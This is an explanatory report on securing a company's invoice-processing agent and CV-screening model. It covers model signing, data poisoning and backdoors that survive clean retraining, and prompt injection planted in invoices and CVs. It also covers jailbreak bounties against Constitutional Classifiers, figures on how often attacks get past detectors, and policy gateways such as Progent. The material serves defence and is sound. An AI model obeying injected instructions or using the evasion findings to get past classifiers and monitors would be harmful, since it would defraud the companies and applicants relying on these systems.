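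A complete signature shows only that someone with the private key signed these exact files, not that the model is safe. Every signature check would still succeed if the team had trained the model on poisoned data before signing it, or if a thief had signed it with a stolen key. An old version with a known fault also keeps its valid signature, so the server should check that the version is on the current approved list.

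Compressed models are harder to verify. Many people run quantized copies, which store each weight less precisely to save memory and often come from someone other than the original publisher. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular repositories of such copies. None recorded enough build details for an outsider to reproduce a file and confirm that it came from the original model. When Liu and Tsai supplied missing build settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly, so better records would make many copies verifiable. A signature alone can't confirm where a copy came from, because a dishonest maker can validly sign a tampered one. If the screening team needs a compressed model, it should do the compression itself, repeat its tests on the result and sign that.

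### File formats and bills of materials

Some model files can run code when a server loads them. The best-known such format is Pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Safetensors is safer because it stores only data. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. It found Pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

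Scanners can look for malicious Pickle files, but PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues. Their own scanner caught all 92 malicious models in a benchmark they built and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Making the server accept only Safetensors files is simpler, though a safe format doesn't remove a backdoor from the weights. The team should also delete the original after converting a Pickle file. *PickleBall* (2025) notes that publishers often leave the old copy beside the new one.

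A bill of materials lists what went into a release. For the screening model, it covers the base model, training sets, software libraries, training code and settings, each with its version and hash. If someone reports a flaw in a library, the team can find every release that uses that library. The list is only as reliable as the information its author enters. Liu and Tsai mention CycloneDX ML-BOM, a standard format for such lists, but none of the specifications they examined requires a record linking a compressed model to the calibration data used to make it. The team should sign the bill of materials and the model together, so that nobody can later attach the list to different files.

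### Who can read the weights

Anyone who copies the weights can run the model outside the company, with no logs or limits, and try inputs until one gets an undeserved score. NIST similarly warns in its January outline that stolen information about a model can help attackers develop better attacks.

Under least privilege, the scoring service's account can read the weights but not change them, and the release program's account can write new versions but not score applicants. Data scientists can work on test copies, and copying the production weights should require a colleague's approval. The team can also encrypt the stored files, log every read and block large outgoing transfers from the scoring server. A tester then tries to download the weights with a data scientist's everyday account. The storage system must refuse the download and send an alert.

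If the base model is public, its weights aren't secret, and only the company's fine-tuning is worth stealing. The team still has to prevent unauthorized changes to the model files. It probably can't inspect the base model's training data, so it depends on the publisher to check that data.

### When a supplier hosts the model

The invoice agent's team can do little of this, because the supplier keeps the training data and the weights. The team sends text and gets text back, so it has no file to hash, scan or sign. It can require these controls from the supplier and ask for a contract that promises advance notice of changes and of the date a version will be retired.

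The team can also pin the version by requesting a specific release instead of a general name that the supplier can point at a newer model. A pinned name is weaker than a hash because the team has to trust that the model behind it hasn't changed. The team should log the version the service reports and run acceptance tests on a regular schedule and before every switch to another version. For example, it could give the agent 300 past invoices with known answers and require the right supplier, amount and account number on at least 297. If the result falls from 299 to 290 with no announced change, the team has a reason to call the supplier. It also needs a fallback in case the supplier withdraws the version, either a second model that has passed the same tests or clerks who can process invoices by hand.

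Acceptance tests are poor at finding backdoors because the testers don't know the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues couldn't distinguish their poisoned agents from harmless ones on standard benchmarks. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned models that did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. They recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, which a customer can do without seeing the weights.

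A customer that fine-tunes a hosted model has to protect the examples it uploads as well. Souly and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so the customer needs to record where its examples came from and check their contents.

### Updating the screening model

Suppose a spring hiring round brings 1,200 applications, 90 interviews and 14 hires. The team imports the records of the 90 interviewed applicants with their outcomes, runs the data checks and freezes the new training set. It then trains the original base model on all the approved data, instead of training the previous release on just the new examples. This takes more computing time, but a bad example doesn't stay in the model after the team has removed it from the data.

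NIST expects organisations to hold back models that miss their quality targets. The team therefore compares the new version with the current one on a fixed set of CVs that it never uses for training. Someone who didn't train the model reviews the results and a list of every change in data, code and settings, then decides whether to approve the release. The release program should not sign a version without that approval. For the first week, the new version can score applicants in the background while recruiters still see the current version's scores. A large difference between the two sets of scores is a reason to stop the rollout.

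If a fault appears later, the team rolls back to the previous release. It has to restore the whole bundle, because nobody has tested the old weights with the new threshold. Practicing the rollback every few months can show whether the team can finish it within a target time, such as 30 minutes.

Rollback may not fix a problem caused by poisoned data, since earlier releases may have learned from the same examples. The source records show when the examples arrived, and the bills of materials show which releases used them. The team can return to the last release from before that date, remove the examples and train again. Training the affected model further on clean data may not remove a backdoor, since the backdoors in the experiments by Hu and colleagues survived several stages of clean training.

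Restoring an old model doesn't correct the scores that the faulty one already gave. The team should record the model version with every score so it can find the affected applicants, score them again and tell recruiters whom to reconsider before the vacancies close.

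## Filtering what the model reads and writes

Signatures and release checks protect the model's files, but an unaltered model can still receive an invoice or CV that contains malicious instructions. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without any action by the user. To guard against such text, a team can check its form, mark it as untrusted, choose a model that ranks instructions by source, and run separate detectors. The team can also check the model's output.

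### Checking the form of an input

Input validation checks a file or message against fixed rules about its form, then accepts it, rejects it or passes on a cleaned copy. The security firm WithSecure lists length, format, language and character set among the things to check. The invoice agent might accept only PDF files of up to ten pages, require an invoice number and an amount, and remove any text that a clerk wouldn't see on the page.

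These rules need few resources, and a tester can check them with a handful of files. But they can miss a hostile instruction written as a polite English sentence in the notes field, where free text belongs. The security site SnailSploit points out that validation can't catch requests that look legitimate but have a malicious purpose. Strict rules also turn away honest people. Rejecting a CV because of the ł in Łukasz would be a false denial by the screening system and unfair to the applicant.

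The research organisation RAND lists "Implement strict input validation to filter harmful or sensitive data inputs" as a control for several risks, including prompt injection. As with NIST's overlays, the team has to replace vague words such as "strict" and "harmful" with its own limits.

### Marking untrusted text

The application combines the invoice with its own instructions into one text for the model. Marking means adding a label before and after the invoice and instructing the model to treat everything in between as data. The training site Lilly Tech Systems suggests XML tags or special tokens as labels. The application should also remove any copies of the labels from the invoice, so that a supplier can't imitate them.

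Marking puts labels around the text but leaves the text itself unchanged, so the model may still follow an instruction between them. It is worth doing because it adds almost no overhead and blocks no legitimate invoices, but the team shouldn't rely on it. Stronger designs keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions.

### Ranking instructions by source

Labels are more useful if the model's developer has trained it to respect them. In an instruction hierarchy, the developer's rules usually come first, then the instructions of the company that built the application, then the user's requests. Text that arrives through a tool, such as a document or a search result, comes last, and the model should not treat any instructions in it as orders. The training examples contain conflicting instructions, and training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one.

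OpenAI's definitions of prompt-injection attacks reflect this ranking. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, a direct injection is a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, while an indirect one arrives in material from a tool.

The model receives instructions from known sources, and its response should follow the highest-ranked one. The model learns this as a tendency, so it can fail when the wording is unfamiliar. It can also fail because the application assigned the wrong rank. If the invoice agent's software pastes each invoice into the company's own instructions, a supplier's text gets the same rank as those instructions. The team can't retrain a rented model, but it can change where the software puts the invoice text.

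Ranking also doesn't establish whether a document is true. An invoice with the line "our bank details have changed" doesn't contradict any instruction, and the agent is supposed to read bank details from invoices. A model that follows the hierarchy perfectly could still copy a fraudster's account number into a draft payment.

### Detectors and the base-rate problem

A detector is a separate model that scores how likely a text is to be an attack. Ordinary software compares the score with a threshold, then passes the text, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. An input detector checks incoming text, such as an invoice, before the main model reads it, and an output detector checks the main model's answer. Either can miss an attack or flag harmless text.

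False alarms matter more than the error rates suggest, because attacks are rare. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Out of a million messages, 100 are hostile and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest messages. The chance that a flagged message is hostile is therefore:

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

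So only about 1 alarm in 100 is genuine. Even catching every hostile message would barely change this. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Alternatively, a second detector could check only the flagged messages. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 98 genuine alarms and 100 false ones would remain.

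Whether a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 is acceptable depends on the volume and on what happens after an alarm. If the imaginary company receives 2,000 invoices a month, it gets about 20 false alarms, which a clerk can easily check. But a real attack arrives only about once every five months, and by then the clerk has seen about a hundred false alarms and may have stopped reading them carefully.

### Constitutional Classifiers

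Anthropic has published detailed results for one set of detectors that guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give information it should withhold. These detectors mainly cover information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample questions and answers from the list. Software then adds variety by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them as known kinds of jailbreak. Two classifiers learn from these samples and a pool of harmless text. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the answer again after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer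 partway through.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most questions in a domain. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One report appeared to succeed, but only because a bug kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Teams therefore need to test both the classifier and the software that acts on its flags.

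The prototype refused many more requests than later versions. A lighter version, trained to block chemical-weapons information, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that got past this design because neither the input nor the output looked harmful by itself. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input. This made the safeguards use about 50% more compute, so they added a lightweight first stage that selects which exchanges need a closer look.

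In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already produced internally while writing its answer, so it costs almost nothing to run. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens to keep one odd word from triggering an alarm. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a small language model, and the system combines their scores:

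z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The score z rises with the estimated probability of harm. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check. The errors of the probe and the classifier are also less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, so the combination catches more than either alone. OpenAI has also added classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect misuse of GPT-5.6 for cyberattacks.

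The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. An attack is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost of the safeguards | High-risk attacks found | Refusals on live traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
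| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in compute. How much refusals improved depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. These figures count refusals of real attacks as well as honest requests, so the rate of wrongful refusals should be somewhat lower.

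The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts of high-risk attacks are so small. If the final system were no better than the old design, and attempts were independent, testers would still have about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two language-model stages, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

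Detectors that cover more topics may interrupt more work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above. The safeguards send a flagged request to an older model instead of refusing it, so a false alarm disrupts the user less.

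These results don't show how well a detector would protect the invoice agent. The Constitutional Classifiers in these tests detect information about weapons, which an invoice with a false account number doesn't contain.

### Checking the output

Fixed rules can check the form of answers as well as inputs. The invoice agent's software might require a supplier number, invoice number, currency, amount and account number, each in its own labelled field, and reject an answer with anything missing or added. SC Media reports that OWASP recommends this kind of check because an unexpected format can reveal that a prompt injection has changed the model's behaviour.

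A false account number or an inflated score from the screening model would still fit the format, but the format does limit what can leak. If the screening model can return only a whole number from 0 to 100, a hostile CV can't make it write out another applicant's address.

When an answer has to contain free text, such as a note to a clerk, WithSecure recommends blocking web addresses, JavaScript and images unless they are on an approved list. If the review screen fetches an image in the note from an outside server, the request can carry private information to whoever runs that server. The list should therefore name specific addresses that the company controls.

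Any program that receives the model's output should treat it as untrusted input. A web page should display the output as plain characters, even if it looks like code. A database should receive it through a query that keeps data separate from commands. OWASP AI Exchange makes the customer responsible for output handling even when a supplier hosts the model.

The team can test this by replacing the model with a small program that returns a chosen piece of harmless test code, so nobody has to trick the model into writing anything dangerous. The control passes if the review screen shows the code as text and nothing runs. This test gives the same result every time and stays valid if the company switches models.

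### Prompt-injection figures from developers

Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards. A single model's rates can vary widely with the attacker. The table gives results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. The detectors in the last column are probes that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them.

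| Test | Without injection detectors | With injection detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,804 known attacks in 37 scenarios | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not tested |
| Attacker that learns, 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios | 9.26% of attempts; at least one success in 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts; 18 scenarios |
| Stronger attacker, same conditions | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 scenarios |

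The security company Gray Swan ran the test of known attacks and built both learning attackers. It trained the attackers on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, an advantage few real attackers would have. An attacker that adapts to a defence is still a better guide to security than a fixed list of old attacks, because a model can resist old attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

The figures also cover more than one model, because a safeguard against cyber misuse diverted many requests from Fable 5.1 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger attacker's test without injection detectors, all the successful attacks were on requests diverted to Opus 4.8, and none were on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Those 2,826 may have been easier, since the safeguard had already diverted the suspicious requests. Even so, the misuse safeguard sent requests to a model that was vulnerable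 to injection, a problem that testing each control separately could easily miss.

Switching models can change how much the detectors help. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the attack success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% on Claude Opus 5, but only from 40.30% to 37.51% on Claude Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning. This is another reason to retest after every change of model.

TechRepublic reports that the Sol version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained. Indirect attacks succeeded more often, at 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These rates come from OpenAI's own test environments, so they don't give the probability of a breach in real use. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

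An agent's vulnerability to attack also depends on how it reaches other software. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a constrained coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Most known successful attacks on Fable 5.1 also involved graphical interfaces. This is a good reason to give the invoice agent a few narrow tools instead of letting it click through the accounting system's screens.

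### How much weight filters can bear

Critics of probabilistic filters argue that a persistent attacker needs only one success. The Fable 5.1 results support them. Against the stronger attacker, detectors cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. PID:one's *OWASP LLM01:2025* quotes OWASP's view that it is "unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention", although PID:one offers detection rules. According to *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026), OpenAI compares prompt injection to the manipulation of human employees instead of treating it as simply a matter of filtering inputs.

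Defenders of filters reply that filters make attacks harder. Four jailbreaks got the model to answer all eight questions under the older classifiers, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one did so under the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Getting past a classifier can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two evasion methods on a set of hard science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

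Repeated attempts are also less effective than they would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. At the weaker attacker's 2.05% success rate, 200 such attempts would have succeeded at least once in about 98% of scenarios. The attacker actually succeeded in 18 of 40 (45%), because its successes were concentrated in some scenarios. Anthropic adds that a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with each attempt.

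That risk exists only if somebody investigates the alarms. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends feeding suspicious inputs and outputs into the organisation's existing incident detection. One alarm about an invoice is weak evidence, as the base-rate example showed, but alarms on five differently worded messages from one sender are much stronger evidence. Five alarms on the same template might only mean that the detector wrongly flags that template.

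Defenders also argue that filters can catch attacks that permission rules cannot. When the harm lies in the text itself, as with instructions for making a weapon, there is no tool call to deny. Whether such an attack succeeded can also be disputed. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's claimed bypass of Fable 5's safeguards and concluded that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only public information. Anthropic was judging its own product, but a raw count of bypasses would not have shown where the outputs came from or whether the information was already public.

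How much a team should rely on a filter therefore depends on what else can stop the harm. The invoice agent has a fixed rule against paying unregistered accounts, so its detector can be a lightweight extra layer with a lenient threshold. The screening model has no equivalent rule, because an inflated score looks like any other score, so its team has to rely more on detection. The team can have a person read each flagged CV, remove any hidden instruction and run the scoring again. It shouldn't reject flagged CVs automatically, because with the error rates and share of attackers in the base-rate example, that would turn away about a hundred honest applicants for every attacker it stopped.

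## Checking each action before it runs

The invoice agent can use a lenient detector because software outside the model checks each payment before it happens. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* uses the term "controlled autonomy" for this arrangement, in which the agent can request an action but separate software decides whether the action runs.

The harness turns the model's output into actions, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. A policy gateway sits between the harness and the tools. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for checking tool calls rather than the model's reasoning. The first is that everything an agent does to the outside world goes through a tool call. The second is that a tool call has a fixed structure, with the name of a tool and its arguments,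 which are values such as an amount or an account number. Software can compare an amount with a limit without interpreting free text.

A gateway limits what the model can do, but doesn't stop a malicious invoice from misleading it. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) compares the gateway to an operating system, which limits what a harmful program can do even if someone tricks a user into running it. The paper also cites advice from the US agencies CISA and NSA, and their allies abroad, to evaluate the policy at every call instead of once when the agent starts. For example, if the finance manager removes a supplier from the register at noon, an agent that started at nine should not be able to pay that supplier afterwards.

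### Identity and credentials

If the invoice agent logged in with a clerk's password, it would have all the clerk's permissions, and nobody could tell from the logs whether the agent or the clerk had acted. The agent therefore needs its own identity, with only the permissions its task requires. Chia Der Jiun, managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), said in November that some users give agents the login details for their financial accounts, and advised against it because there is too little assurance that it is safe (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*).

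Knowing which agent is asking doesn't settle what it may do, especially when agents pass work to one another. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, give the example of an audit agent that reads invoices and asks a specialist agent for help. The specialist might have permissions that the audit agent lacks. Their solution is to let a delegated task use only the tools that both agents may use:

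tools for the task = caller's tools ∩ helper's tools

Spending limits can't increase along the chain, and any requirement for human approval carries over. An attacker who controls the invoice agent therefore can't release money by asking a more powerful agent to do it. In Tripathi and colleagues' evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8% of events that violated a policy, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks.

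The gateway is the best place to keep the credentials for the tools. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* describes a design in which the agent holds no credentials and the gateway attaches the right one after it approves a call. A hijacked agent then can't leak credentials or reach a tool directly. This works only if every tool and every outgoing connection runs through the gateway. One password forgotten in a settings file would let the agent bypass it. Progent has a similar gap when it runs as a separate proxy, because it can't monitor tools built into the agent. A tester can check for such gaps by sending a request from the agent's server directly to the accounting system, which must refuse it.

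Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft, but expiry alone doesn't prevent replay, in which an attacker resends a valid request. In the prototype from *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, every request carries a signed token containing the request's identifier and the requester's role. The tokens never expire, and the prototype keeps no record of the identifiers it has seen, so an exact copy of an earlier request would pass. The invoice agent could then pay the same invoice twice. Even if tokens expired after ten minutes, an attacker could resend a request within that time. To prevent replay, the gateway also has to store each identifier until its token expires and reject any repeat.

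### One rule for every request

The prototype's rule for whether a request x goes ahead has four conditions, and all of them must hold (⟺ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and"):

Execute(x) ⟺ A(x) ∧ P(x) ∧ V(x) ∧ (R(x) ≤ τ)

A(x) holds if the signature on the request's token is valid. V(x) concerns attestation, which is evidence that the program about to carry out the action is running the expected code. R(x) is a risk score from 0 to 100, and τ is the threshold, which the researchers set at 75. P(x) holds if the request satisfies four fixed rules:

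- The requester's role may use this tool.
- Only an administrator may touch restricted data.
- The data belongs to the requester's own tenant, meaning the customer or business unit whose records the system keeps apart from everyone else's.
- A request that someone has delegated has a trust value of at least 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The agent can't supply the facts that these checks rely on. The service that issues credentials sets the role and tenant, and the gateway reads the tool and arguments from the call itself. Even if an instruction hidden in an invoice changes what the agent requests, it can't give the agent the administrator role.

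The risk score is a weighted sum:

R = 0.35 × prompt risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × compliance risk + 0.20 × 100 × (1 − trust)

Prompt risk comes from a detector that reads the request and any retrieved text. User risk reflects how unusual the user's behaviour is, and compliance risk reflects how sensitive the data is. Each is scored from 0 to 100.

Suppose the invoice agent proposes a payment of €8,400 after reading an invoice that the detector considers very likely to be an attack, with a prompt risk of 90. The clerk who started the task is behaving normally, so the user risk is 20. The compliance risk is 60 and the trust value is 0.8. The score is:

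R = 31.5 + 5 + 12 + 4 = 52.5

The request is well under the threshold and goes ahead if it meets the other conditions. Even a prompt risk of 100 would only raise the score to 56. With a user risk of 0, the other three terms can add up to at most 35 + 20 + 20 = 75, which the rule allows. The risk score therefore can't stop any request from a user who looks completely normal, such as a clerk who receives the attack in a supplier's invoice.

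The weakness comes from adding the risks together, which lets low values offset a high one. Changing the weights doesn't necessarily fix it. With the most prompt-heavy weights the researchers tried (0.55 for prompt risk and 0.15 for each of the others), the same payment would score 64.5. The team could instead set a separate limit on prompt risk, so that a clerk looks at any payment with a prompt risk above 80 regardless of its other scores, but it would then have to accept the detector's false alarms.

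### What each check added

To test the checks, the researchers generated 2,000 structured requests, of which 1,093 were attacks and 907 were harmless, and ran them through six configurations. They counted false denials among only 555 of the harmless requests, because the other 352 came from users who lacked the necessary permission and should have been refused.

| Configuration | Attacks blocked | Share blocked | False denials |
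| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role rules only | 737 | 67.43% | 0% |
| Role rules and tenant rule | 790 | 72.28% | 0% |
| All four fixed rules and the risk score | 815 | 74.57% | 4.68% |
| The same, with signed credentials | 823 | 75.30% | 4.68% |
| The same, with attestation instead | 823 | 75.30% | 4.68% |
| Everything, with a signed record of each decision | 823 | 75.30% | 4.68% |

The full system blocked 86 more attacks than role rules alone, and the tenant rule accounted for 53 of those. That rule caused no false denials, and a well-configured conventional access list can enforce it without a gateway. Before spending time on risk scores, a company with several subsidiaries should therefore make sure its invoice agent can't reach another subsidiary's records.

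The rule on delegated requests blocked another 15 attacks and wrongly denied 20 legitimate requests. The risk score blocked 10 attacks and wrongly denied six legitimate requests. It blocked so few attacks because only 2.7% of them scored above 75, and none scored above 84.8. Lowering the threshold to 50 would block 91.67% of attacks but also deny 37.66% of legitimate requests. The score might work better in real use, because the study assigned user risk at random, which added noise to the score.

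The signed-credential check and attestation caught the same eight attacks, all in requests that satisfied every fixed rule. They overlapped because every test request with a bad credential also had a tampered program. A further test separated the two faults and used ten generated sets of requests. Of the 92 attacks that got past the policy, the credential check caught 61, attestation caught 58, and the two together caught all 92. Neither would catch an attacker who had stolen the signing key.

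The totals hide large differences between kinds of attack.

| Attack family | Attacks | Succeeded with role rules only | Succeeded with every check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory poisoning (planting false information in an agent's stored memory) | 145 | 93 | 84 |
| Policy conflict (exploiting rules that contradict each other) | 77 | 45 | 37 |
| Prompt injection | 206 | 101 | 96 |
| Tool abuse | 192 | 42 | 40 |
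| Data exfiltration | 130 | 13 | 13 |
| Cross-tenant access | 91 | 53 | 0 |
| Compromised credentials | 101 | 9 | 0 |
| Privilege escalation (asking for a tool that the role may not use) | 151 | 0 | 0 |

All the attacks that still succeeded involved requests for a permitted tool, at a permitted level of sensitivity, in the requester's own tenant. Only the text that prompted each request was malicious, and the fixed rules don't check text.

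These percentages don't predict how often attacks would succeed against a real company, because the researchers designed both the attacks and the rules, and no language model took part. The perfect result on privilege escalation shows only that someone had switched on the relevant rule. The first table shows the set in which the policy layer improved most on role rules, by 7.14 percentage points compared with an average of 6.2 across all ten sets. The comparison between layers is more useful, because their order was the same in every set.

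The checks add too little delay to justify leaving them out. The rules and risk score added a few microseconds or less to each decision. Signing a record of every decision raised the median delay to about a tenth of a millisecond, which is still far less than a model takes to answer. The measurements left out network delays.

### Replaying attacks from AgentDojo

The researchers also tested the design on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks they hadn't written. Its agents do everyday tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack, while attackers plant instructions in the material that the agents' tools return. Each of its 949 pairs combines a user task with an attacker goal.

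The gateway applied two fixed rules in this test. Any recipient, bank account, web address or other destination had to appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory. High-risk actions, such as deleting something or changing a password, required a matching word in the user's request.

The gateway blocked 523 of the 588 attacker goals that the researchers could judge (88.9%). It blocked 143 of 144 in banking and 238 of 240 in office work, but only 79 of 120 in travel and 63 of 84 in Slack. Some of the Slack attacks sent a phishing link to a real colleague, whose address was in the directory. Some of the travel attacks asked for a hotel review or a calendar entry, neither of which has an outside destination. Similarly, a check on the bank account would let the invoice agent pay a false invoice from a registered supplier.

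The rules left 91 of 97 user tasks unaffected. Five of the six failures were Slack tasks in which the agent had to invite someone whose email address it had read on a web page. Letting the agent add such addresses to the directory would fix these tasks, but then an attacker could get an address added in the same way. The supplier register has the same weakness. If the gateway replies "account not in register", a hijacked agent could ask a clerk to add the account. The phone call that confirms a new account therefore has to go to a number the company had before the request.

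The researchers ran this test without a live model, replaying the tool calls that the benchmark lists for each attack as if the agent had obeyed every planted instruction. This is stricter than live use in one respect, because real models ignore many such instructions. But the test is also lenient, because an attack counted as blocked if the gateway denied any one of its listed calls, and a live agent might have reached the same goal by another route. Likewise, the results on the 91 tasks show only that the gateway allows the necessary calls, not that an agent would complete the tasks. The researchers did not judge the other 361 pairs, mostly because AgentDojo lists no calls for them.

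### Rules written for a single task

A rule that suits every invoice has to be loose, since the agent may need to pay any registered supplier almost any amount. Progent tightens the rules for each task. For one invoice, a simplified policy in its style might be:

```
forbid draft_payment when { not (currency = "EUR") }
allow  draft_payment when { supplier = "S-1042" and amount <= 6200 }
```

For each call, Progent checks the tool's "forbid" rules, then its "allow" rules. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. A draft for €6,200 to supplier S-1042 passes and one for €6,201 doesn't. After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message that explains the refusal so the agent can try something else.

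Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every invoice, so a language model drafts it from the user's request before the agent has read anything from outside. The model then proposes changes as the agent learns more, for example after the agent looks up the purchase order. At that point hostile text might influence the proposal. Progent therefore passes each one to a solver, a program that can settle this kind of logical question exactly. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

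A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs approval if it allows anything that the old policy didn't. The team can leave that approval to a person or to a fixed setting.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with live agents running on GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on the agents' ordinary work. With only the first draft of each policy and no later changes, it fell to 2.5%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining ASB attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. In the main tests, they automatically approved every change that widened a policy, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, and only 6% of the changes widened a policy and so needed approval.

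The 1.0% isn't comparable with the 11.1% of attacks that got past the gateway in the replay, because the replay assumed that the agent always obeyed the attacker. With no defence, GPT-4o did what the attacker wanted in only about 40% of cases.

The solver's guarantee also depends on how good the first policy is. Suppose that policy lets the agent draft a payment to any account, and a malicious invoice causes the policy-writing model to limit payments to the fraudster's account. The new policy allows fewer calls, so it takes effect without approval. Progent lets an organisation add permanent rules that task policies can't override, and the check against the supplier register should be one of them. These rules need to be written carefully, because if one explicitly allows a call, Progent lets it run without checking the stricter task policy.

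*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when they write these policies by hand, even with Progent's checking tools, and that automatic updates still depend on a model to recognise malicious text. The solver only reduces that dependence. Progent also doesn't cover attacks that stay within the agent's permissions or affect only its text output, so it wouldn't stop the applicant-screening model from giving an inflated score. Designs such as CaMeL, which track where each value came from, can stop some attacks that checks on single calls miss.

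### Duties, and rules that conflict

Progent's rules specify which calls may run. Many company policies also require actions afterwards, such as reporting any payment over the legal limit. Joshi and colleagues built a prototype, AgenticRei, that can express such requirements. It uses deontic logic, the logic of what someone may, must and must not do, and has four kinds of statement: permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which waive an obligation in stated circumstances.

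The main financial example is a payments agent that may make high-value payments only with a signed approval from a treasury authority named in the policy. Permission to pay comes with an obligation to file a report with the US financial-crime authority within 15 days, but a dispensation waives the report for legally exempt customers.

AgenticRei records the obligation before it returns the result of the action, so the agent can't avoid incurring it. The agent may still fail to file the report, so the system tracks the deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it. Where possible, the team should give such duties to ordinary software. For example, if the gateway writes the log entry for each payment, the company doesn't have to rely on a model to do it.

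The example also contains two rules that contradict each other, since one prohibits high-value payments and another permits them with approval. The imaginary company could easily write a similar pair:

- No payment above €10,000 may go out.
- A payment with two approvals may go out.

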